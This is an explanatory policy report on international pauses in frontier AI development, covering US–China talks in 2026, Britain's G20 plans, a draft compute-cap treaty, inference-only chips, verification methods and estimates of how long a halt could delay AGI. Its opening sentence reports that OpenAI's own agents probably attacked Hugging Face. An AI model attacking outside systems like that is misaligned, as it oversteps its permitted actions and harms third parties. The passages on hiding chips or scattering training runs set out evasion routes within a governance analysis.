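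It is also difficult to identify who caused an attack. OpenAI took more than a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A government whose data centre failed might have to decide within hours whether the cause was a foreign power, criminals or its own AI. The threat of sabotage might be more useful as a reason to negotiate, because a country that fears it has something to gain from letting inspectors confirm that its projects are harmless.

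### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have both said that AI is dangerous, but neither has offered to slow down. In 2025 Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could have its headquarters in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

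When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he wrote that it would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and that America should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Beijing responded mainly to these last two points. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

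Trump described calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Within the same two days, the Chinese government had treated pacing as an American plot against China.

When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump nevertheless agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's statement also included the channel and a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters at the same time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

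They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and were due to work out the details of the incident channel. Before the talks, Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In the payoff tables' terms, he sounds like someone with a low C. A day earlier, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told the summit that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

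The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting rests on one official's account. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and competing for AI supremacy. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

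Bessent's version could cover far more than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But a White House statement included the 2024 understanding, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported at the time. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

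| Date | What the two countries agreed | Evidence | Limit on developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | White House statement, echoed in a Chinese summary | None |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Statements from both governments | None |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Statements from both governments | None |
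| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's account; Xinhua's is more general | None |

An incident channel could still be useful in an assurance game. If an AI agent based in one country attacked the other, officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it. Regular contact may also help each side learn how worried the other is. But neither side can use the channel to check whether a laboratory in the other country is secretly training a stronger model, so it provides little of the assurance that a joint slowdown would need.

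### Britain's plan for the G20

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, includes the United States and China. In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of non-binding American guidelines. Governments that follow them would regulate AI sector by sector, create no new regulatory bodies for it and consider what is lost by delaying useful products. Eastland notes in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that even China and Russia supported the text. The principles were due to go to the G20's leaders for formal adoption at their December summit.

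Britain takes over the group's presidency after that summit and wants something stricter. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", where it could build itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the "Manchester Compact" he hopes to agree:

- People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
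- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. The institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also said it was highly uncertain. The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami meeting.

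None of the four guardrails limits how fast companies may develop AI. The first could slow them down a good deal if countries read it as a ban on training models that people can't control, but a vaguer reading would change very little. The third might need a new inspection body, which the Carolina Principles discourage.

The timetable is slow too. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham concedes that the world can't wait that long to act. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to exist by then if nobody slows down.

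Britain also has to avoid offending Washington. During the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration proposing a global oversight regime for frontier AI. Neither Britain nor the United States joined them, according to an Armenian-language report by mitk.am (2026). According to the same report, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had cleared them. As of 4 December, officials expected Burnham to begin with private talks and make no substantive move in Miami, according to Politico, as summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One of Politico's sources spoke of building a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on common tests, but it couldn't set the pace of frontier development if the United States and China stayed outside.

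### Does a large lead make it safe to slow down?

If no agreement is possible, the leading country might slow down alone. The argument is that democracies could build a lead over China and then use the extra time to work on safety. Amodei wants to keep chip restrictions in place, which fits this plan.

The size of a country's lead limits how long it can slow down before a rival catches up. A country that is one year ahead can stop for a year, or work at half speed for two, if the rival continues at full speed. If a chip shortage held the rival to half speed, the leader could stop for two years.

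Trump claimed in September that America led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. He gave no source. If he is right, the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for safety research would use up roughly the whole lead. But KPBS reports that Chinese models are just as capable as American ones by some measures, which would leave America no lead to use for that research.

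The two claims could both be true. A model can match another on a published test and still do worse at long, unfamiliar tasks, and American companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making advanced chips. That lead affects the supplies for future models and would help a slowdown last longer, but it doesn't show how far apart the two countries' models are today.

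Copying makes the lead even harder to judge. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from Claude and GPT models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the method. If Chinese developers do depend on copying, they would slow down when the Americans stopped, because they would have nothing new to copy. But they could also close most of the gap soon after each American release, and a rival that stole the model itself could close all of it immediately.

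The nearest competitor is usually another American company anyway, so the United States would have to restrain all its own developers first.

Under Roussel and colleagues' formula with C set at 2, a leader strong enough to win 88% of races in which both sides do the same thing should pause even if the follower keeps racing. Pausing lowers the risk of disaster from 15% to about 6%, but it also lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. A cautious president might accept that trade, but one who thinks AI is almost completely good would see only the 26-point drop in the chance of beating China.

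Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from America's lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the term "AGI Racing" for the general position that a country should avoid anything that slows its own development and should try to slow its competitors'. They argue that the policy has severe problems even if one judges it only by national self-interest and grants much of its supporters' view of the world.

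The lead strategy also makes a joint slowdown harder. Chip controls would make it safer for America to slow down alone, but Beijing calls them containment, and they give China reason to suspect that any proposed limit is meant to keep it in second place. In *AI 2040*, China accepts a deal because it is losing and the deal guarantees a tie. To get such a deal, an American president would probably have to offer something similar, such as equal limits or a share of the benefits, and so give up part of the lead that was supposed to make slowing down safe.

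## What an international halt would forbid and how it could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to a halt, they would have to define what it would forbid, and each would need a way to catch the other cheating. The most detailed attempt so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. They call its numbers guesses and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

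Under a newer plan, from October 2026, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Under either plan, inspectors would have to find the chips that companies have already bought and work out what those chips are doing.

### The draft treaty

#### What developers could still train

The draft limits compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Developers could train models with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to submit their code and data beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³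 FLOP.

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep letting developers do more with the same compute.

Despite its title, the treaty would stop AGI too. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build such a system, so a company couldn't defend itself by showing that it only wanted to match human abilities. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

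#### How many chips a banned run needs

The draft measures hardware in multiples of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a realistic figure. The length of a training run is then

seconds = FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A thousand chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Sixteen chips need about 156 million seconds, or five years.

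| Compute | Significance | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval above this | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Limit on retraining existing models | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit on new models | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | A higher cap, proposed by Anthony Aguirre | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9.5 months |

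Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would take two years instead of five to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their maximum speed, and that they run slightly closer to that maximum.

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists, and an owner with 16 would need years to complete even the smallest banned run. A registered data centre with 100,000 chips could do it within a working day. One such run would probably not produce anything dangerous with today's methods, but inspectors would have little warning if a large site stopped cooperating.

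#### Registering the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find all its groups of chips above the limit and place them in declared buildings. It would give the technical body a register of the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval and have to give two weeks' notice. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, which stops an owner from reporting good chips as scrap and hiding them.

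Chips and data centres could remain privately owned. A large data centre could stay where it is and keep running existing models for customers. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

#### Restricting research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the compute needed to train it, because such advances would undermine a fixed compute limit. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many sites, since both would make cheating easier to hide.

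Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields, tell them what research is prohibited and punish those who do it.

#### Inspections and punishment

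An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. If one country suspected a secret site in another, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could make up to 20 such visits to each country a year.

But the council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so under the draft, China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look very suspicious, and both countries would still have their own intelligence services and full access to the technical body's data. The veto power would still be a serious gap, because the other country would have to either accept the refusal or move on to punishment.

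The council could demand closer monitoring, make a violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A country that took such action would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other countries would promise not to retaliate.

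This is close to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, except that each country would know in advance what might provoke an attack, which makes an accidental war less likely. But it is much harder to believe that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after a missile had hit one of its data centres.

#### Countries that don't join

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines for making them to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the members decided to forbid that too. Access to chips would be a reason to join, and members could take protective actions against any non-member that tried to build superintelligence.

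Scher and colleagues think worldwide enforcement is necessary because the leaders are only slightly ahead. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without restricting anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

### A higher cap

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed much looser limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit and about fifty times what GPT-4 took. He would also bar anyone from running a model faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

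The second cap addresses a danger that a limit on training does not. A company with a capable model can get far more work out of it without further training by running many copies or running it faster. The draft treaty has no comparable cap on running models, although its technical body could restrict how fast chips operate to distinguish running from training.

Aguirre's training cap was well above the largest training runs when he proposed it, but companies may since have reached it. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the total would be between 4 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips are several times faster, so Astra may well be over the cap. If it is, diplomats would have to decide whether to accept a higher cap or require companies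 to build smaller models than they already have.

### A pause built into the chips

Fithian is one of more than two dozen researchers who published a working paper in early October on a "hardwired" pause. He and the philosopher Wesley Holliday explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, the United States and China would both stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models but can't train new ones.

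#### Why a chip might run a model but not train one

During training, chips adjust a model's internal numbers in a great many small steps. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin. Training therefore needs fast connections between chips as well as a lot of arithmetic.

Inference has two phases. The chip first reads the whole question at once, which also takes heavy arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, it has to fetch the model's numbers from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with each one.

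A chip that fetches 3 trillion numbers a second and performs two operations on each does 6 trillion operations a second, about 0.6% of what an H100 can do. Operators use more of the chip by answering many people at once, but *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) still puts the use of arithmetic units at a single-digit percentage while a chip writes answers. A designer could therefore remove most of the arithmetic units and keep the memory, and the chip would write answers almost as quickly.

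A chip like that would be far too slow for training. If it kept 5% of its arithmetic speed, a training run like Astra's, which took four to six months, would take roughly seven to ten years on the same number of chips. Slow connections between the chips would lengthen it further.

The reading phase is harder to deal with. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how chipmakers have already begun to split inference between two kinds of hardware. Nvidia now pairs its own processors with chips from Groq, whose inference business it bought for $20 billion, and AMD has a similar arrangement with Cerebras. But an ordinary AI processor still handles the reading phase in these systems, and that processor can also train models, so commercial pressure alone will not produce a complete set of inference-only hardware.

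One solution is to build the model permanently into the chip, as the Toronto company Taalas has done with the HC1, which contains a small model from Meta. Nobody can retrain the main model because its weights are part of the circuit. The company claims that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that no independent tests had appeared.

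The HC1 shows that such a chip is possible, but not yet that it would work for a frontier model. Its model has only 8 billion internal numbers and already fills a very large chip. At the same density, a model with a trillion would need 125 chips. The HC1 also has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust the model's behaviour. Even a hardwired model can therefore change a little, though somebody would have to train the adapters on other hardware.

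#### What happens to existing chips

Factories would need time to produce inference-only chips, so the plan can't start with them. In the meantime, governments would have to register the existing training chips and check that nobody was using them for training. They would phase those chips out as inference-only ones became available.

A halt would be easier to check because AI chips wear out. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports technical estimates that they last one to three years, but those estimates are for chips used heavily at high temperatures. A government could keep chips usable for much longer by storing them in a warehouse, so inspectors would have to see old chips destroyed instead of waiting for them to fail.

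*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, says a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Mint's English version, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, also suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" for chips capable of training AI.

#### Would the economy suffer?

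Supporters of the hardwired pause argue that countries could keep most of the economic benefit of AI, because companies and the public would still use existing models. A pause might even make those models cheaper to run, because building a chip for a single model is a much better investment if that model will stay in use for ten years than if a better one may replace it within months.

Some analysts agree that existing models would keep the industry busy. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" from a pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Investors were more worried, and that Monday Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4%, Intel's 6% and those of SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, 11%.

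Both reactions make sense. A hospital that uses an existing model would lose nothing immediately if the next one were never built, but much of the value of AI companies depends on future models. The shares fell after mere talk of a voluntary slowdown, and a ban on the chips at the centre of Nvidia's business would be a far greater shock, even if the company could eventually sell inference-only chips instead.

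### How inspectors could check

Mauricio Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Some use security features inside chips, some use separate equipment around the chips, and some rely on people. Inspectors need several layers because each can miss something and a cheater would have to defeat them all at once.

#### Following chips from the factory

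AI chips have one of the most concentrated supply chains in the world. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors they contain, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. All the machines that print the finest circuits come from the Dutch company ASML, which buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint, so nobody is likely to smuggle one.

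Under the draft treaty, officials would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is the country most likely to develop its own chip supply chain. It can already build the second-best type of chip-printing machine, though Fithian told Nautilus that China still needs components from abroad.

Chips already in use have left records too. Manufacturers know whom they sold to, and businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities so that they can deduct its cost. No international body collects and compares these records. They are also less useful against a government, which can order its own tax office to withhold its records.

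#### Finding data centres

Large data centres are easy to find because they need so much electricity and cooling. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, which would draw 15 megawatts. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen chips use about 24 kilowatts, no more than a few home chargers for electric cars, and could sit in an ordinary office.

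Satellites, electricity records and spies can already be used to check for violations. They are best at finding large sites, which matter most because a cheat would need a huge number of chips to advance the AI frontier. Fithian argues that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so secretly diverting enough for a run like Astra's would take a large share of the country's supply.

#### Visiting the site

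Once a country has declared a data centre, inspectors can count the chips, check their serial numbers and install seals and cameras. Nuclear inspectors already use these methods. Visits would show whether chips had disappeared, but inspectors could not see whether the remaining chips were secretly training a model, because they would look the same if they were answering customers' questions.

#### Working out what a chip has computed

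The simplest method is for inspectors to replace the fast cables between chips with slower ones, which would make large-scale training impractical with current methods but still allow inference. This needs little new technology, although researchers might find ways to train over slow connections.

Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, and compare them with the operator's declared work. Suppose a site's 1,000 H100s were busy for 30 days in a month, but the declared work accounts for only 20. In the other ten days, the chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, a third of the number needed to train a banned model.

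To find out whether the declarations are true, inspectors could repeat some of the work. The operator would record the model's starting numbers, the code, the data and the result. Inspectors would pick parts of the record at random, run them again on a trusted computer and see whether they got the same result. If a fraction f of the parts is false and they check k of them, their chance of finding at least one false part is

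1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the record is false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, so inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the calculations. But chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so engineers have to make the calculations repeatable or decide how large a difference to accept.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more automatic system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. Inspectors could later collect the snapshots, and the developer would have to prove that each came from a legal training run. A developer couldn't hide an illegal run by leaving it out of its records, because the chips would have kept evidence of it.

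Such a system works only if the owner can't tamper with the chip, and current chips aren't secure enough against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that it would take two to five years to develop security features that could resist such a government. They hope engineers could then add these features to existing chips within another one or two years. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since those estimates appeared in 2024.

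*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that states might abandon chip monitoring even if it works, merely because they think it too likely that a rival has found a way around it. Their last resort would be to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be easy to check, but nobody could use those chips, even for existing models. A halt would therefore sacrifice much more if it began before better verification methods were ready.

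#### Asking people

A secret project needs skilled staff, and any of them might report it. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from punishment, cancel secrecy agreements that prevent them from reporting violations, and offer asylum to them and their families. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and track where they work.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. That is few enough to keep track of. If a secret project employed 200 people and each had a 1% chance of reporting it each year, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would report it that year. If fear of the police reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 18%. The 1% and 0.1% are invented, but they illustrate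 why whistleblowers are more useful in open societies, and why China might feel it was giving away more than it gained if it expected American violations to be as well hidden as its own.

#### What is ready

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production, sales and tax records | Who received chips | Records exist, but no international register |
| Satellites and electricity use | Large data centres | In use now |
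| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Missing or added chips | In use now in the nuclear industry |
| Slow cables, power and network measurements | Signs of large-scale training | Mostly existing equipment, little tested against governments |
| Repeating declared work | False declarations | Needs development |
| Secure monitoring inside chips | What each chip is doing, even from a distance | Two to five years, then time to fit it |
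| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Could begin quickly, but needs legal protection |

The methods for finding chips are thus well ahead of those for checking what the chips do.

### Where a halt could fail

#### Missing chips and scattered sites

The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s (a hypothetical figure), the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects governments to miss would equal 150,000 H100s. They could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours, and 10²⁷ FLOP in about six and a half months.

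Missing chips would have to be together to be used for a single training run. If 150,000 are missing because thousands of small firms forgot to register them, no one can use them that way, but if one government has hidden them all, the treaty has already failed. Inspectors would need to know which explanation was more likely, and they can't work that out from the percentage of chips missing.

A cheat might also keep the chips in small, separate groups and connect them over the internet. Sixty-three groups of sixteen H100s, just over 1,000 chips in total, would cost about $32 million. If they worked together perfectly, they could complete a banned run in a month, though no single group would be large enough to need registration. The draft counts chips that share a task as one cluster, so its rules would cover these groups, but inspectors would still have to detect that they were sharing a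 task.

Real groups would do worse because slow connections would leave chips idle. Matching the 100,000 chips used for Astra would also take 6,250 such sites. If inspectors found only 1% of them, they would still have more than 60 to investigate. Scattered sites are therefore a serious threat to the draft's low limit, but a poor way to build a frontier model unless methods improve a lot.

#### Models that can do the research

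The draft allows people to keep using existing models, based on a judgment from August 2025 that these models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic makes that judgment look out of date. That matters because, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments need to control how people use it.

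Inference-only chips would block the usual form of recursive self-improvement because, as Holliday rightly says, nobody could practically train a successor on them. But an existing model running on them could still invent more efficient training methods. Anyone with hidden training chips could apply those methods immediately, and everyone else could apply them when the pause ended.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having software check every prompt and answer for forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so these checks would give high confidence that the ban was being followed only if nearly every relevant group of chips had the software. Governments would also need to monitor what people ask their AI systems, which is far more intrusive than counting chips in a warehouse. A treaty that took effect before models could do much research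 would not need this monitoring.

#### Research and free speech

A ban on AI research is harder to enforce than a ban on large machines, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach and inspectors might never hear of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that inspectors examine the code and data from permitted training runs for unapproved methods. This would reveal a forbidden discovery if someone used it at a monitored site, but not if they used it in a secret data centre.

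The boundary would also be hard to draw, because some techniques that make models safer also make them more useful. An official who refused doubtful cases could delay alignment research, and so might the ban on modifying models in Sanders and Casar's bill.

In the United States, courts would have to decide whether the government can forbid people to publish or teach mathematics and computer science. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret even if a private person discovers it, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether that is constitutional. The Court might have settled the question in 1979, when a magazine planned to print an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because they expect the rest of the treaty to fail without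 it, which is probably right if the halt is to last for decades. A halt of two or three years could work without most of the research ban.

#### Breakout and withdrawal

A country that wanted to race again could also openly take back control of its chips. The others could then respond only until it finished a decisive system. The time it would need to do so is called the breakout time, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that this time shrinks during a pause even if everyone obeys the rules, because countries keep adding chips.

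Suppose breakout would take twelve months when the pause begins, and each country's stock of training-capable chips doubles every year. Breakout would then take six months after the first year, three months after the second and six weeks after the third. If the other country needs four months to notice and respond, the agreement stops protecting it during the second year. It might then withdraw out of fear, although nobody has cheated.

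*AI Breakout Time* proposes that negotiators agree on a minimum breakout time instead of a fixed limit on chips or compute, as they did for uranium enrichment in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They could then tighten the chip limits whenever the breakout time became too short. For the same reason, the draft treaty lets its council cap the yearly production of AI chips. The hardwired pause would go further by reducing the number of training-capable chips each year. A country that wanted to break out in the eighth year might first have to rebuild part of the supply chain.

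Any member could also withdraw from the draft treaty with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. A small country might comply, but if the United States or China left in order to build superintelligence, it would be unlikely to give up the means of building it, and neither could easily force the other to comply.

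Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. Each of the two countries could install switches able to permanently disable the other's chips, or chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. Countries could also put their most important data centres on the territory of a third state, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These measures would make withdrawal less useful, but they would also give a rival or a hacker the power to shut down hospitals, banks and armies that had come to depend on AI.

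## How long a limit on AI development would delay AGI

Even if a limit on AI development works as intended, it can delay AGI by much less time than the limit lasts, because competitors outside it keep going and researchers inside it learn to do more with what they have. A few simple formulas show how much delay remains after these effects. They can't predict when AGI will arrive, because estimates of the most important input differ by a factor of twenty.

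### When one company pauses

Suppose the leading company is on course to build AGI on a certain date, and its nearest rival would get there a time L later. If the leader pauses for a time d, it finishes d late. But if d is longer than L, the rival gets there first. The arrival of AGI therefore slips by at most

min(d, L)

which means the smaller of the two. A pause by a company that wasn't going to be first makes no difference to the date.

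The best AI models have only a short lead over their competitors. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year. The tenth-best model was therefore a little over four months behind the best.

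Anthropic's six-week delay can set AGI back by at most six weeks, and only if Anthropic leads by at least that much. If its lead is one month, the maximum setback is one month, and if another company is ahead, it is zero. The actual setback is shorter because Anthropic's smaller research projects continue. OpenAI's two-week pause in August could have delayed AGI by no more than two weeks, and it stopped only one stage of training.

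These limits on the delay assume that the rival maintains its speed. A rival that depends on copying the leader's models would slow down too, which could delay AGI by more than L. When several companies pause together, L becomes their lead over the closest company that doesn't join. If the nearest rival is one month behind and everyone else is a year behind, persuading that rival to join raises the maximum delay from one month to twelve.

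### How long a compute cap holds

A worldwide cap on training compute leaves no rival free to continue, but it weakens every year as methods improve. Let R be the compute that AGI would take with today's methods, C the cap, and g the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. After t years, AGI takes only R/gᵗ. The cap stops preventing AGI when that figure has fallen to C, so it holds for

t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

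years. Nobody knows R. If it is 10,000 times the cap, which is an invented ratio, the cap holds for 8.4 years when g is 3 but only 2.2 years when g is 60.

The delay is shorter than that, because AGI would have taken some time to arrive anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose that would continue without a cap, and that governments set the cap at the size of today's largest run. The results are:

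| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Cap holds for | AGI without the cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.0 years |
| 6 | 5.1 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 16 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |

There is a way to do this without guessing R. If AGI would arrive in T years without the cap, a cap at today's level delays it by

T × ln(5) / ln(g)

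years. For someone who expects AGI in one year, the cap adds about 18 months if g is 3 and less than five months if g is 60. The closer AGI is, the less time such a cap buys.

Each tenfold reduction in the cap adds 2.1 years to the delay when g is 3, or about seven months when g is 60. The draft treaty's cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, so it would hold for an extra 6.3 years in the first case and 1.7 years in the second.

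Regulators could also keep lowering the cap as methods improve, but *The Closing Window* warns that they probably could not do so once a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. Under the draft treaty, the problem would arise earlier, because anyone may keep 16 H100 chips without registering them. In a year, those chips can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the treaty's cap. Once better methods had reduced the computation needed to train AGI to the cap, another fivefold gain would let those 16 chips train it in a year. That gain would take about 18 months when g is 3 and less than five months when g is 60.

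### Where the values of g come from

The figure of 3 comes from an earlier paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given performance fell. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to an efficiency gain of a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

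The figure of 6 comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which models capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

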